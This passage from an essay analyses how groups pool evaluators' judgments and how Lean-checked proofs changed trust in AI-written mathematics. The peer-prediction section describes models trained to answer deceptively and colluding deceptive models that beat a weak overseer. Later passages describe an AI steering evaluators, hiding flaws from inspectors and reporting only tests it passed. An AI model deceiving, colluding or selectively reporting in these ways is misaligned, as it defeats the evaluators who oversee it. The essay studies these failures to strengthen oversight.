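This can go badly wrong for surprising truths, because the usual method pushes probabilities away from 0.5. Five posteriors of 0.17 are below 0.5, so it makes them lower, although all five evaluators found evidence in favour. The group should push away from the prior instead. If n reports contain as much evidence as m independent ones, then

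$$\text{group's odds} = \text{prior odds} \times (\text{LR}_1 \times \dots \times \text{LR}_n)^{m/n}$$

| Independent tests that the five reports are worth | Posterior, pushing away from the prior of 0.05 | Posterior, pushing away from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.0004 |

The usual method makes sense when about half of all claims are true. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) asked 376 people to give a probability for each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. A person chosen at random was right about 62% of the time, and a majority vote about 70%. With large groups, averaging probabilities gave the right answer 75% of the time, and averaging log odds 77%.

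Adding the log odds instead of averaging them gives the same verdicts but different probabilities. The sums were highly overconfident and the averages were underconfident, so people's evidence must have partly overlapped. To estimate how much, an organisation needs past claims with known answers. A manipulator could then exploit the estimate by giving everyone the same misleading material on a new claim. If past reports were together worth three independent tests and the new ones are worth only one, the group would give the claim a probability of 0.77 when it should be 0.17.

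### Giving better judges more weight

An organisation that collects only votes can still give more weight to people with better records. If evaluators' errors are independent and an evaluator is right with probability p, the best weight is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, give an example with five experts who are right with probability 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A simple majority of them is right 82% of the time. If each vote is weighted by the log odds that the expert is right, the weights are 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.85 and 2.2, so the best expert outvotes the other four combined and the group is right 90% of the time. The weights don't have to be precise. If someone who is right only 60% of the time sets the weights by estimating how often each expert would agree with that person, the group is still right 89.8% of the time.

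The experiment by Stinson and colleagues suggests that real groups can benefit too. The researchers used 600 claims with known answers to correct for each person's bias, overconfidence and inaccuracy. Averaging the corrected log odds raised accuracy from 77% to about 82%. Applying the same correction to everyone brought no improvement, so the gain came from tailoring the correction to each person.

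This method also fails in the opening example, because no set of positive weights can turn five rejections into an acceptance. An evaluator's general record may also be the wrong one to use. If evaluators accept 40% of surprising truths and 10% of comparable falsehoods, an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a rejection has a ratio of 0.67, and a single weight per person can't express that difference.

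A manipulator can also build up weight by judging easy claims correctly, then use it on the one claim they want to influence. An account that is right about easy claims 99% of the time earns a weight of 4.6, equal to the combined weight of 11 people who are each right 60% of the time. An organisation could make this harder by keeping separate records for easy and difficult claims.

When there are no known answers to check against, an organisation can estimate evaluators' accuracy from how often they agree with each other. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does this for panels of language models, using methods that consistently beat majority voting. But if most of the models share a mistaken belief, their agreement will make them look accurate and make any model that is right look unreliable.

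### Votes that beat expectations

A group can sometimes find the right answer even when most of its members are wrong and there is no record of anyone's past accuracy. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

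Suppose 40% of evaluators accept a claim, but on average they predicted that only 25% would. A majority vote rejects the claim, but the surprisingly popular rule accepts it because more evaluators accepted it than predicted. To see why this rule can be sensible, suppose everyone knows that 40% would accept the claim if it were true and 10% if it were false. Nobody knows whether it is true, so everyone's prediction falls between 10% and 40%. The actual share will therefore be above the average prediction if the claim is true and below it if the claim is false.

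A prior of 0.43 produces the numbers in the example. Evaluators who accept the claim have a posterior of 0.75 and predict that 32.5% will accept it. Those who reject it have a posterior of 0.33 and predict 20%. With 40% in the first group and 60% in the second, the average prediction is 25%.

Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence levels can't always identify the right answer, even when everyone is a perfect Bayesian. They illustrate this with simple models of two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina:

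| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

In this table, only the predictions distinguish the questions, but asking voters for their priors would work too. In the model, the voters' prior for yes is 0.58 for Philadelphia and 0.33 for Columbia. For every two yes voters and one no voter, the combined likelihood ratio is 0.29 for Philadelphia, which favors no, and 6.4 for Columbia, which favors yes. Both answers are correct.

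In the original experiments, Prelec and colleagues found that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and the rule had little chance to overturn the majority.

The art experiment comes close to showing with real people how voting suppresses surprising truths. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals recognised it only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted this shared knowledge once for each of them. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50% to about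 25%.

Later tests have been less impressive. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, applied the rule to sports and elections:

| Predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule |
|---|---|---|
| American football, all participants | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| American football, tested experts | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
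| US elections, tested experts | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| US elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Basketball, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

These differences are small, and statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat the rule in all three studies. This isn't very surprising, because nobody already knows who will win next week's game, the way a minority may know a state capital. The rule had more success in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), which extended it to ranking items and found that it outperformed conventional voting rules.

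Ai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, majority voting in panels of language models gives the right answer a larger expected margin. They suggest that the models share fewer systematic errors than people do, which leaves less for the rule to correct. That may be true on standard benchmarks, but models trained on similar text are probably most likely to be wrong together when the truth is surprising.

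The rule can't select the claim in the opening example, because nobody votes for it. It can also accept false claims. If the group underestimates how many people have high enough priors to accept an AI's bare assertion, the claim will look surprisingly popular whether or not it is true.

Far fewer manipulators are needed to pass a false claim under this rule than under majority rule. Suppose the claim with a prior of 0.43 is false, so 10% of honest evaluators accept it and, on average, they predict that 21% of the group will. If just over 10% of the whole group are manipulators who accept the claim and predict that nobody else will, it passes. Under majority rule they would need about 44%. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging dishonest predictions by paying people for accurate predictions and for surprisingly popular answers. This might work on paid raters, but not on someone who gains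 more from the verdict than from the payment. An AI system could also lower honest people's predictions by telling them that hardly anybody will believe its claim.

### Peer prediction for AI oversight

Peer prediction rewards a person or an AI system for giving an answer that helps predict other participants' answers, so nobody needs to know the truth. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, propose it for evaluating and training AI systems that are stronger than their supervisors. A weaker model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant is to give a particular answer. It then reads another participant's answer and makes a new estimate. The second participant's score is

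$$\ln P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \ln P(\text{target's answer})$$

where the source is the participant whose answer the expert read and the target is the one whose answer it predicted. If reading the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.3 to 0.6, the source scores 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 0.15, the source loses the same amount.

The method can score a minority answer above the majority one. In the example where 40% accept a true claim and 10% accept a false one, suppose the claim is true and the expert knows these rates and the prior of 0.43. Participants who accept the claim then score 0.06 on average, and those who reject it score −0.03 on average, even though most participants reject it.

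Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone shares the same prior, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. When priors differ, they prove an approximate version of this result for large pools drawn from the same population. But another equilibrium may give an equal reward. For example, if every participant swapped "true" and "false", their answers would predict one another equally well. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes a similar weakness in the original peer-prediction method, which can reward uninformative answers at least as much as honest ones.

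The experiments used only AI participants. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer-prediction scores from a 135-million-parameter expert. Retraining restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. Direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked even when the size gap was more than 100-fold.

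These results are more encouraging for detecting lies than for finding the truth. In one test, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness never exceeded 0.19, and it was negative with the largest experts. Average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02).

Collusion is a serious weakness. When at least two of the four participants were deceptive, an expert with 7 billion parameters gave deceptive answers higher scores than honest ones. A much smaller expert did better, but the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The method might therefore favor false answers if a manipulator controls half the pool, or if training teaches most of the models the same falsehood.

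A truth that only one participant knows poses a different problem. In slides about their work, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a participant has no incentive to reveal information if it knows that nobody else has any trace of it, because the information won't help predict anyone's answer. They suggest making the pool large and diverse, possibly by adding people, so that no participant can be sure it is the only one who knows. They describe this as more of a heuristic than a solution, and it would not help with a truly unique discovery.

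### Talking first, or combining first

Discussion can solve the problem in the opening example. If the five evaluators describe their tests to one another, each can multiply the ratios and reach 0.98. They may also discover that two of them ran the same test, which no formula could detect from their probabilities. But the group should not then multiply again, because all five reports of moving from 0.05 to 0.98 would rest on the same five tests, and treating the reports as independent would count each test five times. Dietrich and List therefore recommend multiplying probabilities when people have private information and averaging them geometrically when people share all their information, as they might after a discussion.

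Sharing conclusions is riskier than sharing evidence. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that some researchers have found crowds to be less accurate when their members can communicate. Even sound evaluators can copy one another's mistakes. Suppose 25 of them give a claim a prior of 0.5, each runs a check that is right 70% of the time, and they announce their verdicts in turn. If the first two both reject the claim, the third should reject it even after a favourable check, because two unfavourable checks outweigh one favourable one. Everyone after that is in the same position and also rejects the claim.

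For a true claim, the group ends up copying a mistaken rejection about 16% of the time, and adding more people doesn't help. If the same 25 people voted secretly, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. With open voting, a manipulator could have two accomplices speak first, and every later evaluator would follow them as long as nobody suspected the two.

Evaluators can get most of the benefits of discussion without this risk if they write down their priors, posteriors and sources of evidence before anyone speaks. They can then use the discussion to identify overlapping evidence, and combine what remains after removing the duplicates. This takes much more effort than a vote, and a dishonest evaluator can still invent a test result that nobody else can repeat.

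## Evidence that does not depend on trust

A made-up test result stops being persuasive once anyone can repeat the test. In autumn 2026, AI companies released proofs that anyone could check, and these settled many famous mathematical problems, some of them against experts' expectations.

The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 AI-written papers that solved 372 major open problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the AI had failed on more than 90% of the problems OpenAI gave it. Even specialists found the papers hard to read. One of the solved problems was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the AI's proof impossible to read without AI help, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Aaronson, also a computer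 scientist, was still fairly sure that the proof was right because it came with a Lean certificate.

### How a proof checker changes the odds

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so that a computer can check every step. The kernel, which does the checking, is relatively simple, and people can read it. Formal proofs used to take enormous effort. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can fill space, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

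Suppose that a correct proof always passes the check and that a false claim passes once in 10,000 times. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. The table compares it with the assertion from a suspect source discussed earlier, which had a ratio of 4:

| Prior | Posterior after the assertion | Posterior after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.9999 |

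The evaluators with priors of 0.01 and 0.5 are 76 percentage points apart after the assertion but one point apart after the check. At an acceptance threshold of 0.5, everyone with a prior above about 1 in 10,000 accepts the claim after the check, so it would usually pass even if the group required unanimity.

The figure of 10,000 is an illustration, since nobody has measured how often false claims pass. It also assumes that a manipulator can get a false claim accepted only by luck. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the source is a manipulator, and a manipulator has a 1% chance of finding a bug in the checker that lets a false proof through. The ratio then falls to about 480, and an evaluator with a prior of 0.01 ends with a probability of 0.83. A second checker with an equally rare and unrelated bug would cut the manipulator's chance to 1 in 10,000 and restore the original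 ratio.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless asked to. Still, Lean's developers encouraged other people to write checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote one and formally proved that it can't accept a false proof.

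### What changed the experts' minds

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. It held that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for this problem needs time

$$2^{cn}$$

Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on this hypothesis or a stronger version of it. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger version or the Unique Games Conjecture, but that researchers were unlikely to disprove either soon. In October 2026, AI proved the conjecture and refuted both versions of the hypothesis.

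OpenAI released its refutation, with a Lean proof, on 26 October. Two days later, Fortnow called the hypothesis "toast" in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), though he had not verified the proof himself. By then Anthropic had also released a refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler one.

Running the new algorithm could not have convinced anyone. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version that achieves the paper's main result tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so all the evidence had to come from the proof.

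Expert opinion was also wrong about matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω operations, and the school method gives ω = 3. By August 2026, researchers had lowered the best known value to about 2.371. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" that the true value was 2. Aaronson doubted this but had no strong argument for a higher value.

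OpenAI's October release included a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 2.25. In Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), Bill Gasarch called 2.25 a "very pretty number" and therefore a plausible final answer. He proposed, half in jest, to believe that it was optimal if nobody improved on it within 23 days. A failed search is evidence of optimality, but usually weak evidence. If researchers had an even chance of finding any better method in that time, their failure would favor optimality by a likelihood ratio of only 2. The 23 days ended on 17 November. A week later, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI released a 111-page proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

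The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The low prior applied more to the claimed proof than to the hypothesis itself. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's Claude model, written as 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that just reading the code would take one person more than 13 working years.

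Computers checked the proof in a few hours. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of release, and that an independently written checker had accepted the full proof by 19:05. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the maintainers of Lean and its main library expressed "full confidence" in the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file.

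On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. An expert had spent months reading Masullo's proof without settling whether it was right, while a day of machine checking settled that question for Alpöge's, which nobody had read. The comparison is a little unfair to Masullo, whose draft came out a year earlier than planned.

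It's harder to say how much Lean changed opinion. These reactions come from a few prominent writers, not from a survey. OpenAI's system also had a strong record by late October, and several people had posted their own refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so Fortnow had other reasons to be confident. The Riemann proof is the clearest evidence of Lean's effect, because there was no written argument to persuade anyone.

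A checked proof settles one theorem, but people can still disagree about what AI will do next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasters had expected a proof around 2035 and, as recently as July, in the 2040s. Within a week of the announcement, the probability on one betting market that P versus NP, another great problem, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, which Mowshowitz considered an overreaction. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow gave up predicting what AI would prove next but still believed that P versus NP needs techniques AI won't find on its own.

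### What people still have to check

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains how to judge AI-written Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). There are four questions to ask:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people care about?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

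Software can mostly handle the last three, but the first usually needs a person. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, also sees the main risk in the first, since Lean might verify a different theorem from the one intended.

Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

$$a^n+b^n=c^n$$

when n is a whole number of at least 3. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would come to light when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous, because a valid proof of it could exist.

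A successful proof is therefore some evidence that the statement is right, but it can't rule out that second kind of mistake. Buzzard discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that the AI proved it. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

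The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because experts had already vetted a formal statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The Lean community put that statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Developers could likewise have people write and agree on formal statements before an AI system tries to prove them.

Many of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release need closer reading. About 45% came with Lean code, but Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with such code, the code left out the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who noticed only that a paper had Lean code could easily assume it did.

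If that assumption is wrong, the result could change greatly. If 13% of false main theorems came with valid code for something else, valid code would have a likelihood ratio of only about 7.7. An evaluator with a prior of 0.01 would end at 0.07 instead of 0.99. Running all 36 checkers wouldn't help, because they would all be checking the same wrong statement. Having someone read the statement would help far more. Szeider did this for the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that the Lean statement was correct. It gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis.

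A valid Lean proof may also be weak evidence that the accompanying paper is correct. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof for OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't match the written proof. The theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who learns the argument from the paper might learn a faulty one.

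OpenAI has retracted three papers from the October release because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean prevents errors. About 55% of the papers had no code, so if the retractions were independent, all three would come from that group about 17% of the time even if Lean made no difference. If a single mistake caused all three, they amount to little more than one case. The better reason to trust Lean is that its kernel checks every step and would reject one that depended on a wrong sign.

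The absence of Lean code isn't strong evidence against a paper either. If 45% of correct papers had code and no incorrect ones did, an evaluator with a prior of 0.5 who found no code should still give the paper a 0.35 probability of being correct. Some correct results are awkward to formalise. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a step so obvious that an earlier post on the proof had left it out. The step is only that a computer can carry out some simple operations on strings of bits reasonably quickly, but proving this in Lean is very complicated.

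### Believing a theorem without understanding it

Some mathematicians and philosophers object to accepting proofs that no person understands. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made an early version of this argument in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because their colleagues read it, discuss it and use it in their own work. Nobody would do this for long, tedious computer verifications, they said, so these verifications could not earn the same trust.

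The autumn's results answer part of this objection. Mathematicians did put a lot of shared effort into the Riemann proof, but they examined the statement and the checkers instead of the 17 million lines. They have also begun to make some of the other proofs readable. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the faster method three weeks after its release. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simplification a month after the original refutation. Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas from the Riemann proof will take years.

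In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people should be able to share and understand a proof. Part of its value is that a mathematician can, in principle, work through it without taking anybody's word. Someone who runs Lean can also repeat the check without trusting Anthropic, but has to trust the software and the people who vetted the definitions.

Mathematicians rely on one another a good deal. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow describes starting from the assumption that any new proof is wrong. Yet Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proofs of some of the field's major theorems and relied on their authors and other readers. A Lean proof of such a theorem would reduce the trust required.

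Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, separates belief from knowledge in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that people have verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and doesn't claim to know that one is true before studying it and being personally convinced. Mathematics teachers routinely challenge students' claims that the teachers don't doubt, because answering the challenge helps the student understand the claim better, which a Lean certificate can't do for anyone.

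Cutts recounts that a year before the Riemann proof, Jordan Ellenberg went further and said that a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis would not count as a proof. He objected that such a proof would produce no understanding, which is not a reason to think the theorem false.

These critics have good reasons to want more than a certificate. A proof that people understand may suggest ways to solve other problems, and working through it could reveal that the formal statement is subtly wrong. But apart from that last possibility, their arguments don't give an evaluator much reason to doubt that a theorem is true.

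If a ballot is badly worded, evaluators who want to understand a proof could end up rejecting a correct result. Suppose that 101 mathematicians are each 99% sure that a theorem is true, but 60 of them won't accept a proof until they understand it. If they are asked "Do you accept this proof?", the majority will say no. A developer who trained a model on that verdict would penalise a correct result. It would be better to ask separately how likely the theorem is to be true and whether the explanation is good enough.

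### Claims that nobody can prove

Forecasts, safety assessments and policy advice depend on facts about the world that don't follow from axioms, so no program can check them the way Lean checks a proof. Proving part of an argument may help only a little. Suppose a formal proof shows that a control program meets its specification, but evaluators think there is a 30% chance that the specification covers every serious danger. They should still give the whole argument no more than a 30% chance of being sound.

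For such claims, evaluators can still use partial checks that don't rely on the source's honesty:

| Claim | What other people can check | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem with a formal proof | Every step | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Forecast | The outcome, once it is known | Whether past accuracy will carry over |
| Safety assessment | Repeated experiments, searches for planted flaws | Whether the tests resemble the real danger |
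| Policy advice | Figures, sources, small trials | Whether results will generalise, and which outcomes matter most |

The outcome of a forecast often arrives too late to help with the decision, and one outcome may reveal little about the forecaster. In an example from Mowshowitz, Claude gave an effort like Alpöge's a 0.05% chance of succeeding within a 40-day window. The proof did appear, an outcome 100 times as probable under a rival forecast of 5%. If it had not, that outcome would have been only 1.05 times as probable under Claude's forecast as under the rival one. Judging forecasts of rare events therefore takes many questions, and a good record on questions that resolve within weeks may not carry over to ones that take decades.

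A developer can test a safety inspection by planting flaws in a system and seeing how many the inspectors find. Suppose they find 80% of planted flaws and never report one that isn't there. If they then search a new system and find nothing, the likelihood ratio is 5 in favour of there being no such flaw, which would raise the probability that there is none from 0.5 to 0.83. A second inspection that found nothing would raise it to 0.96 if the two teams' misses were independent, but teams using similar AI tools may well miss the same things. Real flaws may also be harder to find than planted ones, especially if an AI system has tried to hide them.

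A government can test policy advice in a few places before adopting it everywhere. Choosing those places at random makes the results easier to interpret. A trial can't settle disagreements about values, such as how much economic growth to give up for more security, so evaluators should vote on the predicted effects separately from the recommendation.

All these substitutes become much weaker if the AI system can choose which results to report. Suppose a false claim has a 20% chance of passing any one test, while a true claim always passes. A single pass then has a likelihood ratio of 5. But if the system runs ten independent tests and reports only a success, a false claim will pass at least once 89% of the time, so the reported pass has a ratio of only about 1.1. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the tests themselves or requiring the system to report every result. A formal proof doesn't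 have this weakness, because one valid proof is enough however many attempts failed. OpenAI's system failed on most of the problems it tried, but the theorems it did prove are no less certain.
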